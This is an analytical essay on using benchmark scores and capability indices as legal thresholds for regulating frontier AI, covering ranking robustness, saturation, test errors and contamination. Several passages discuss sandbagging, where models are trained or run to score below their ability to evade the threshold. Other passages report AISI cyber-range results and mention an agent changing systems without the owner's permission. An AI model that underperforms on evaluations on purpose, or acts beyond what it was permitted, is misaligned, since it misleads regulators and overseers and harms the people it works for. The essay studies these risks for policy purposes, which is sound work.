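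Hobbhahn and colleagues test how stable the ranking is by changing the data and ranking the models again. They compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and 0 if half the pairs change places. Leaving out MMLU-Pro gives a tau of 0.913, which means that 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models change places. Adding random errors of typically 5 percentage points to the scores has the same effect. Leaving out both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval changes the ranking more than leaving out any other two tests, with a tau of 0.799, or 53 pairs. Even when they calculate the component from only three randomly chosen models, tau averages 0.81. They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes.

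That conclusion is fair for a ranking. A legal threshold needs more reliable scores, because it always falls between two neighbours in the ranking, and neighbours are the most likely to change places. The tests also assume modest random errors and don't account for a failure that drops one of the best models almost to the bottom.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real implementation would have to be significantly more rigorous. They accept that nobody has fully shown what the first component means. They also treat the question of whether the method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk as outside the scope of their study. Their formula is meant to find models that are as capable as the most advanced ones, and the inference from that capability to systemic risk comes from the law.

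### The screen, the updates and the safeguards

Running six benchmarks on every model would be wasteful, so the proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The rest are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass both stages need the remaining tests and the full formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe these percentages as illustrative.

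The screen works well on their own table. MMLU-Pro eliminates 19 of the 33 models. The next step eliminates three more if falling short on either test is enough, which the wording leaves unclear. The 11 that remain include all nine models above the line, plus Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. The screen would also have eliminated DeepSeek-R1 after the first test, where it scored 49.9%, leaving no reason to examine it again.

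The order of the tests also creates a problem. The agent benchmarks come last, so a model takes them only if it scores high enough on exam questions. A model that was mediocre at exams but excellent at operating a computer would be screened out at the first step. It is unclear how many such models exist, since that depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. But the six-benchmark version was designed to include agents, and the exam screen could exclude them.

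For the agent benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues would require only a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They argue that the regulator needs to know how models compare, not the most that each can do. Using a simple scaffold makes sense for identifying the most advanced models, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker could use a better one.

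A developer who wants to avoid the Act's duties has two options under this system. It can train the model to do badly on the listed tests, or it can run the tests in a way that brings out less than the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer several safeguards:

- Customers use the same benchmarks to compare models, so a low score would damage the developer's reputation.
- Developers may not train on the test questions to move the score in either direction, and regulators could detect this with statistical analysis or through whistleblowers.
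- The regulator prescribes exactly how to run each test, and if it gets a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, its own result counts.
- The regulator can keep hidden test sets.

Reputation is a good deterrent against large reductions in scores, but it does little near the threshold, where giving up four correct answers on GPQA-diamond can be enough to get below it and no customer would notice. The regulator's right to rerun the tests doesn't help much there either, because a model that gets four more answers right is hardly "substantially" better. Hidden tests are more promising because a developer can't train a model to fail questions the developer hasn't seen, though it could still make the model slightly worse at everything.

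Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to revise the benchmarks, the threshold, the list of models and the testing instructions every six months. At each revision, the new threshold should fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest, so somebody must already have decided which models are the most advanced. The formula then extends that judgement to new models.

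The choice of reference model therefore has far more effect than the weights. Using GPT-4o covers nine models in the table, while using o1-preview would cover two. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice for February 2025 and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. They leave the enforcement authority to decide on legal, political and risk grounds.

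### Which of the six benchmarks still work

The proposal treats a benchmark as saturated, and due for replacement, when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule would detect saturation late. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the best models, although the top three scores in their table were 97%, 95% and 94%. Many tests also contain questions with wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. The regulator may lower the maximum to allow for this, but it would first have to find out how many questions are faulty.

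By late 2026, few benchmarks from the original basket remained. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, dropped GPQA-diamond in September because models had saturated it.

| Benchmark | What has happened to it | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it possibly "almost saturated" in 2025 | A cheap way to rule out weak models |
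| GPQA-diamond | Artificial Analysis dropped it as saturated | None at the frontier |
| MATH-level-5 | o3-mini scored 95% in early 2025 | Almost certainly none at the frontier |
| HumanEval | o3-mini scored 97% in early 2025 | Almost certainly none at the frontier |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's audit found faulty test cases | Doubtful |
| MLE-Bench | Still the most demanding to run, along with SWE-bench | Probably the best of the six |

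None of the four tests in the worked formula can now separate the strongest models. The formula's maximum is 4.90, which requires perfect scores on all four tests. By early 2025, o3-mini had reached 3.11, so all improvements since then can raise the score by at most 1.79.

A regulator can replace the tests, but it then has to redo the calculation. It needs scores on the new tests for a wide range of models, and the component computed from those scores has new weights and a new scale, so a score of 0.99 no longer represents the same level of performance. The regulator also has to run the reference model on the new tests before it can set a threshold.

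### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index can avoid this by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI gives the equation as:

> performance(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

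C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, a model with a capability of 130 should score 18%, and one with 150 should score 82%. At 170 the expected score is 98.9%, and at 180 it is 99.8%. The benchmark separates models very well between 130 and 150, but it is saturated between 170 and 180, where a 10-point gain in capability raises the expected score by less than one percentage point.

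A computer estimates the difficulties by finding the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known scores. This works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1% on a mock version of a US competition called AIME. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. Scores from models tested on both GSM8K and the mock AIME show how much those two differ in difficulty, and scores from other models do the same for the mock AIME and FrontierMath. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can therefore be placed on one scale even if the newer model was never tested on GSM8K.

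The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model can get a score without results on every benchmark, as long as it has results on at least four, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues had to fill the gaps in their table with estimates.

Epoch AI's index can be used to check how the formula ranked the 33 models. The index puts DeepSeek-R1 at 139.7, ten points above GPT-4o and ahead of o1-preview and o1-mini, so the formula should have placed it near the top. The index gives almost no support for the formula's order close to the line. Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o (depending on the version) all score about 129, with margins of error several points wide, but the formula placed Qwen above the line, Mistral Large just below it and Llama well below.

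It also shows how much the old formula's ceiling matters. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, the index rises by about 12 points and the formula's score by 2.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, 24 or 25 points above o3-mini, but the formula's score can rise by only 1.79 from o3-mini's before it reaches the ceiling.

Unlike a score from the formula, a model's index score can shift slightly when another model gets a new result, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores and benchmark parameters together. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in a later edition. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold without being changed. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the difficulty and slope of each approved benchmark and freezing them for six months. A developer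 would then use a small computer program to find the value of C that best fits its own test results.

The index shares other weaknesses with the formula. Developers can optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. The index may also understate highly specialised models. A high score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

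A model with a higher overall score can also be worse at a particular task. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. A legal threshold of 165 on the overall score would cover Astra and exempt Fable, even though Fable is better at software engineering. Lawmakers worried about software skills would need the separate score. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, and the cyber security index draws on tests that the general index doesn't use.

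### Lines that move with the frontier

Choosing a new reference model every six months is one way to keep a threshold near the frontier. Another is to define the threshold relative to other models, so that it rises as they improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* does this by counting general-purpose models as frontier if their performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, appears to use a similar rule, under which a general-purpose model is at the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

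On Epoch AI's scale, the one-year line is the best score that any model had reached twelve months earlier. For 1 December 2026, that is 153.1, the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025. On 11 December the line rises to 155.1, because GPT-5.2 Pro will then be a year old. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so its score can't raise the line before November 2027. Developers therefore know a year in advance how the line will move, apart from corrections to old scores.

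The margin of error is wide compared with these steps. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, and at least a dozen models released in 2026 score within it, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.5 just above the line and Meta's Muse Spark just below. The index can't establish whether these models are a year behind, so a law would need a rule for how to treat uncertain cases.

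The width of the band between the line and the best model also depends on how fast the field is moving:

| Date | Best score a year earlier (the line) | Best score on the date | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.3 |
| 1 April 2025 | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18 |
| 1 April 2026 | 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 14 |

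In the spring of 2024, the rule would have covered almost no models except the two best. A year later, it would have covered every model at or above the level of Claude 3 Opus, including many small and cheap ones. Lawmakers who choose a one-year period don't know how many developers they will regulate.

The threshold also depends on whether unreleased models count towards the state of the art. Anthropic used its own version of the index in the safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Globaia reports that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026, it found a higher trend than the company had published, mainly because it included newer unreleased models. If such models count, the threshold rises sooner, and other developers can't work out where it is.

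A moving line makes sense for the EU's purpose because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. Under a strict reading of the Act, a model would have to match the very best to qualify, and perhaps two or three would. A one-year allowance is a workable way to loosen that requirement. A fixed line at GPT-5's score of 150 would have covered one model when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By early August 2026, at least 37 models in Epoch AI's table had reached that score, too many for all of them to count as the most advanced.

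If the law is meant to limit danger, the moving line has the same defect as Bleys's percentage of the best performance, because models drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. The one-year line for 1 December 2026 would no longer cover 11 of those 37 models, including GPT-5 itself. Suppose that a model needs a score of 152 to break into a company's network. The law would have stopped covering models with that score on 18 November 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro turned a year old and the line rose to 153.1, just as such models were becoming cheap and widespread. In 2024, the law would have covered the best models even though every model scored far below 152.

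It is safer to set a threshold for danger at the level where the ability begins, and to raise it only on evidence that defences have improved. There is some case for raising it as the best models improve, because companies also use AI to defend their networks. If their defences improve as fast as the best models, an attack that works in 2026 may fail in 2027, and a model's danger would depend partly on how it compares with the best ones. But some defenders, such as a small hospital with old software, may not keep up. The argument is also weaker for biological weapons, because better models don't make anyone immune.

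Because the threshold moves, lawmakers could try permanently covering every model that was within a year of the frontier when it was released. The legal duties would then still apply to old models, but not to new ones of the same strength. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025 with a score of 151.7, would remain covered, while a model released on 1 December 2026 with a score of 152 would not be covered.

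## How far can the score itself be trusted?

The questions in an exam are a sample of all those that somebody could have asked about the same subjects, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The typical size of this difference is the standard error. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions in *The Order Effect* (2025), a study of how the order of a model's input affects its answers. At a score of 70%, the formula gives:

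> √(0.70 × 0.30 / 14,042) = 0.0039

The standard error is therefore about 0.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 69.2% to 70.8%.

Llama 2's score of 68.9% was 1.1 points below the Center for AI Policy's proposed 70% line, or nearly three standard errors. If its true rate were 70%, it would score this low on only about one sample of questions in 400, so sampling error gives little reason to doubt that Llama 2 belonged below the line. GPT-3.5 is a harder case, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as exactly 70.0%. Scores for single subjects are much less certain. The computer security section has 100 questions, which makes the standard error 4.6 points, so a law could not rely on that section alone.

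The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the answer key is right, that a model's answers don't depend on how the testers present the questions, and that the model wasn't trained on the questions. MMLU has problems with all three assumptions.

### Wrong answer keys

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. The team estimated from the results that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error.

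Some of the errors arose when the questions were copied. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" of a text that it doesn't include. Virology is by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key.

Because of these errors, a model that made no mistakes would probably score about 94%, not 100%. A model that matches the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions by luck needs about 73% on the sound ones to reach a 70% threshold. The errors do little harm if lawmakers choose the threshold by looking at a known model's score, as the Center for AI Policy did, because that score was affected by the same faulty questions.

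Errors do more harm to comparisons between models. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology when they removed the faulty questions. These ranks exaggerate the change, because 16th place was among more than fifty models, while first place was among ten and shared with three others. Only 43 virology questions remained, so a single question separated the leaders' 93% from the next models' 91%.

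In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the key, since knowledge of the subject wouldn't lead them to a wrong answer. The law results may have another explanation. A law question can be unclear because it doesn't name a jurisdiction, and a model that assumes US law could still match the key without having memorised it.

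### The same questions in another format

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in the prompt, trying 30 options such as commas and hash signs. The gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character could put any of these three models in first place. GPT-4o scored 79% with an "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark.

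These extreme results come from a simple set-up that was not designed to maximise any model's score, and an official test is unlikely to use question marks as separators. Telling Qwen which character to expect raised its score by 14 points. A law could avoid most of this variation by prescribing the format, but any single format will suit some models better than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) ranked six open models before and after small changes to the prompt. Padding the prompt with quotation marks and line breaks reduced the correlation between the two rankings to 0.63–0.73, where 1 would mean no change. Even the mildest changes altered the ranking on about half of the tasks.

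The order of the answer options also affects how models rank. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, and five of 11 models changed rank. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.564, meaning 12 of the 55 pairs of models switched order. Three subjects are a small sample, so some of those changes are probably due to chance.

In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on MMLU with the answer options shuffled throughout. They counted an answer as correct only if the model got the question right in both the original and the shuffled version. On this measure, Llama 2's score fell from 69.0% to 58.8%, and the stronger Llama 3 70B's score fell from 78.9% to 72.4%.

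Much of that fall would occur even if the order made no difference, because a model is less likely to guess right twice than once. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 58.7% of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score depends on how the testers count two attempts:

| What counts as correct | Expected score |
|---|---|
| At least one of two attempts is right | 77% |
| The only attempt is right | 69% |
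| Both attempts are right | 61% |

Llama 2's result under the strict rule was only slightly below the 61% in the last row, so guessing probably explains most of its drop. A law that sets a threshold of "70% on MMLU" without specifying the number of attempts would leave it unclear whether this model meets the threshold, since it scores above 70% under the first rule and below 70% under the other two.

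### Questions the models have seen before

MMLU's questions came from the web, and anyone can download the test. Some of it is therefore probably in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 of the questions and found 13.8% of them with the correct answer. The two figures measure different things, because a page that a search engine finds may not be in a particular model's training data.

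A model does not necessarily score higher on questions that appeared in its training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared scores on clean and contaminated MMLU questions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA scored 46.5% on clean questions and 46.9% on questions that had leaked with their answers. The 7-billion version did slightly worse on the leaked questions than on the clean ones. But these were weak models, and stronger ones may memorize more.

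Rewording the questions is one way to test for memorisation, because a model that has only memorised a question should do worse when the words change. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 questions, and the average score of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Their evidence is weak, partly because with only 100 questions each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points after the rewording, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the testing.

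Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built a new exam of the same type from questions on more than 1,000 websites. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU, and Llama 2 scored 52.2%, compared with 68.9%. It would be easy to read these differences as the effect of contamination, but the team also tested its changes one at a time:

| Version of the exam | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
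|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| New questions, before rewriting | 79.8% | 65.3% |
| The same questions, reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% |
| Reworded, with the options shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% |
| As above, with "None of the other choices" as an option in about half the questions | 73.4% | 58.2% |

More than half of GPT-4o's fall came from the new questions, which Zhao and colleagues had chosen to be harder. The last step also makes the exam harder, whether or not a model has seen the questions. Rewording and shuffling, which should leave the difficulty unchanged, lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 2.5. Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop when they applied the same changes to MMLU itself, and took this as a sign of more leakage there.

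Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in every suitable MMLU question with "None of the other answers". OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and GPT-4o from 84% to 58%. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that it was biased against the new option. The modified test therefore measures more than memory.

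Sánchez Salido and colleagues also tried the change on a private set of university entrance questions that no model could have seen. On the English version, o3-mini lost 15 points, compared with 24 on MMLU, and GPT-4o lost 16, compared with 26. Contamination of MMLU would explain the smaller losses, but so would a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

Together, these studies suggest that contamination adds a few points to a typical score, not the 15 or more that the headline comparisons imply. A few points still matter near a threshold. If GPT-3.5 Turbo lost the same 2.5 points on MMLU that it lost to rewording and shuffling on the new exam, its score would fall from 71.4% to 68.9%, below the 70% threshold.

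### Little room at the top

Among the highest-scoring models, errors of a few points make up most of the remaining differences. The leading models of early and mid 2024 scored between 86% and 88%, about six points below the practical maximum of 94%. GPT-4o was 1.7 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and 4.6 points ahead on the harder exam by Zhao and colleagues. A change in the prompt could easily erase a 1.7-point gap, though sampling error alone wouldn't.

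MMLU is useless for ranking the best models because their scores are already close to the maximum. Harder tests such as MMLU-Pro only postpone the problem, because scores on them also approach the maximum as models improve.

A threshold of 70% on MMLU is far enough below the maximum to avoid saturation, but it covers small models that lawmakers didn't mean to regulate. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 70.9% in 2024, two points more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lawmakers can exclude small models by raising the threshold, but a threshold of about 90% is so close to the maximum that which models cross it depends on errors in the test.

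### What happens when the score becomes a target

All these errors would exist even if nobody had an interest in the result. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For MMLU, the regularity is that models with higher scores generally know more. If customers or regulators act on the score, developers have a reason to raise it without making their models know more, and the score becomes a poorer guide to what models know.

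Developers don't have to cheat for this to happen. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies "training on the test task". A developer might add questions and answers to the training text, or choose the text that leads to the best benchmark results. The model never sees the test's own questions, but it gets practice at that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

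"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 open models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning by the developer. At the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, and the gap shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

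As a check, the researchers took only the older models and trained one copy of each on practice questions. Those copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU, about the same as the newer models' lead. When the researchers gave both sets of copies further training on practice questions, the difference disappeared.

The researchers could also make the gap appear and disappear by changing the format. In the alternative format, the model doesn't see a list of lettered options, and the testers check which answer it finds the most likely continuation of the question. They tried both formats on MMLU and on two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense):

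| Test | Gap without listed options | Gap with multiple choice | Gap with multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models gained a similar lead on two other tests just because the testers listed the answer options. Memorising MMLU's questions shouldn't have given them that lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

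They also measured how much the best MMLU score at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. When the models had equal practice, the improvement was only a sixth as large. This comparison leaves out some of the progress in AI. It holds compute constant, while the strongest new models also used more of it. Some newer models were also much smaller than older ones with the same score, which makes them cheaper to run. Still, a 7-point gain from practice is more than six times the gap between Llama 2's score and the 70% threshold.

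Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a benchmark as a contract between its designer and a developer. The designer decides how much each question counts, and the developer spends money where it raises the total most cheaply. In the simplest case, with one question and one way to improve on it, the best weight is:

> v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of a better result, x is how easily effort improves it, s is how much the result varies by chance, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. When x is 1, the question should count for 80% of its value to society if r × s is 0.25, and for half if r × s is 1. MMLU's average weights every question equally, so a developer gains as much from a question about nutrition as from one about computer security, and will work first on whichever is easier to improve.

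Haupt and colleagues estimated these costs for questions from MMLU and several other tests, using versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve on half of the questions, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a third, and further pretraining on 14%. The costs may be different for large models, but the result fits the evidence on practice, since fine-tuning or reinforcement learning was usually a cheaper way to raise the score than further pretraining.

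### Why a legal threshold reverses the incentive

A developer that wants customers has reasons to practise for the test and publish the most flattering result. Haupt and colleagues list selective disclosure, contamination and choosing the prompt format to suit the model among the known distortions of published rankings. In the experiment with separators, GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters, but a company that reported only the best result could advertise 79%.

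If a law imposes duties on models that score above 70%, developers have more reason to want a low score. OpenAI could choose one of the formats that put GPT-4o below the threshold. Developers can also deliberately make a model score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

The threshold also changes which results a regulator can believe. A developer has no reason to exaggerate by reporting 85% when 69% would have spared it a licence, and a model can't easily get 85% without either knowing the material or having memorised the test. A reported 69% is much less informative, because it could come from a weak model or from a strong one whose developer wanted to avoid the law. Customers reading an advertisement, by contrast, have more reason to doubt high scores than low ones.

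Marketing tends to produce scores that overstate a model's ability, while a legal threshold encourages scores that understate it, which are harder for regulators to correct. The threshold might do some good by giving a developer whose model scores just above it a reason to remove leaked test questions from the training data, which researchers have wanted for years.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, whether to raise their score or lower it. Zhao and colleagues keep 10,000 questions private and planned to publish another 10,000 of similar difficulty. Before publication, a model's scores on the two sets almost always differed by less than one point. If a model later does much better on the public set, it has probably seen those questions. But when questions are secret, developers can still train on other multiple-choice questions,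 and they can't check in advance whether their model's score will cross the threshold.

Secret questions are also harder to correct. Gema and colleagues found MMLU's errors because they could read the questions. Zhao and colleagues relied largely on three language models to check theirs, and they accept that some errors may remain. A regulator would need independent experts to review the hidden questions, and each reviewer could leak them. If the regulator sends the questions to a model running on a company's computers, the company can record them. The regulator would therefore have to replace the questions regularly and show that each new set was as hard as the last.

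Regulators could also run the tests themselves, which would stop developers from choosing the format. This is practical for models from a few large companies, but much less so for the thousands of fine-tuned models that the 70% threshold might have covered. At three days of work per model, the most that Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for a benchmark, testing the 3,276 results that a commenter found for Llama 2 would keep about 45 people busy for a year. MMLU should take less time, but trying several formats would mean running it several times. The regulator would also need access to each model before release. Official testing wouldn't by itself reveal a model that was underperforming on purpose.

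A regulator could also use the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which gives every model the same practice before the test. This removes differences in preparation, whether they raised or lowered the score, and takes very little computation compared with the original training. However, the regulator would need permission to train a copy of the model, and companies that keep their models' weights secret may refuse unless the law requires it. The result would also describe the practised copy, not the product that customers use. This is reasonable if the law covers what a model could become after fine-tuning, but harder to justify if it regulates the product as sold.

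Developers' concern for their reputation discourages low scores at no cost to the regulator, but only while customers care about the benchmark. When the best models all score about 88% on MMLU, customers have little reason to use it to choose between them, and a developer can accept a low score without losing much business. The law could count the highest score a developer has published anywhere, so that the developer couldn't advertise one score and report another. But developers could avoid this rule by no longer publishing MMLU scores, and the regulator would then have to rely on its own tests.

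## What does work as an agent demand that MMLU does not test?

An agent that can explain why passwords need salts can still fail to repair a web shop. It can stray from its plan, overlook a failed test, misuse a tool or fail to use something it read an hour earlier. It can succeed at a job once and fail when given the same job again. It can also finish the job by changing systems without the shop owner's permission. Answers to single exam questions like MMLU's give little evidence about how likely these failures are.

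### Many steps in a row

MMLU questions are separate from one another. A wrong answer about nutrition has no effect on the next question, about law, and the final score is an average. In a long task, each step builds on the ones before it, so a single failure can end the attempt. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then pⁿ:

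| Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time usually fails a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time usually completes it. MMLU couldn't show this difference even if answering a question were like taking a step, because the share of its questions that are faulty is far larger than the 0.9 points separating the two agents.

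The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of long chains in computer security, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 a month later, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports. Working backwards from these results gives the success rate per step:

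> 0.3^(1/32) = 0.963
>
> 0.6^(1/32) = 0.984

A gain of two percentage points per step doubled the completion rate. Changing the prompt can shift an MMLU score by more than two points. The exact figures are uncertain, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%.

Tests of single skills can miss such differences even when the skills are relevant. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks one at a time, slightly more than Mythos Preview, but finished The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

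AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Yet on the single-skill challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol was often close behind GPT-6 Astra, with 94% against 100% on simulated network attacks, 51% against 52% on evasion, and 85% against 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's challenges are not the steps of AISI's range, so the two results can't be combined in one calculation. Still, the formula would lead one to expect small differences in single skills to become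 a large difference over a whole task.

### Mistakes, tools and memory

The formula is only a rough guide, because steps are not equally hard and agents can recover from mistakes. AISI's results for The Last Ones don't fit it well. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, an agent should complete about 18 steps per attempt on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged nearly 18 steps, where the formula gives 12. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, although by the formula an agent with that average should finish about one attempt in five. Some of this may be chance, but the agents seem to have completed the early steps fairly dependably and then got stuck at a few hard ones. If so, a model that learns to pass one hard step can improve very suddenly.

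Recovering from mistakes makes a large difference to how often an agent finishes a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes finishes a 32-step task in 3% of attempts. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98, and it finishes the task in 52% of attempts.

Mistakes that an agent doesn't notice have the opposite effect. If the web shop's agent wrongly concludes that a single file contains all the password code, it will edit that file, test it and report success. Every later step depends on that mistake, so further errors become more likely, whereas the formula assumes a constant risk.

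MMLU gives almost no evidence about either kind of behaviour, because nothing reacts to the model's answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can at most look for contradictions in that reasoning. Two models with the same score could respond quite differently when told that a test has failed.

MMLU also doesn't test the use of tools. Its questions show the right answer among four options, so the model only has to recognise it. An agent must decide which tool would help, write the call in the exact form required, and interpret the result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the agents on its Zero Energy range "built or repaired their own tools" and designed experiments to test their hypotheses. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

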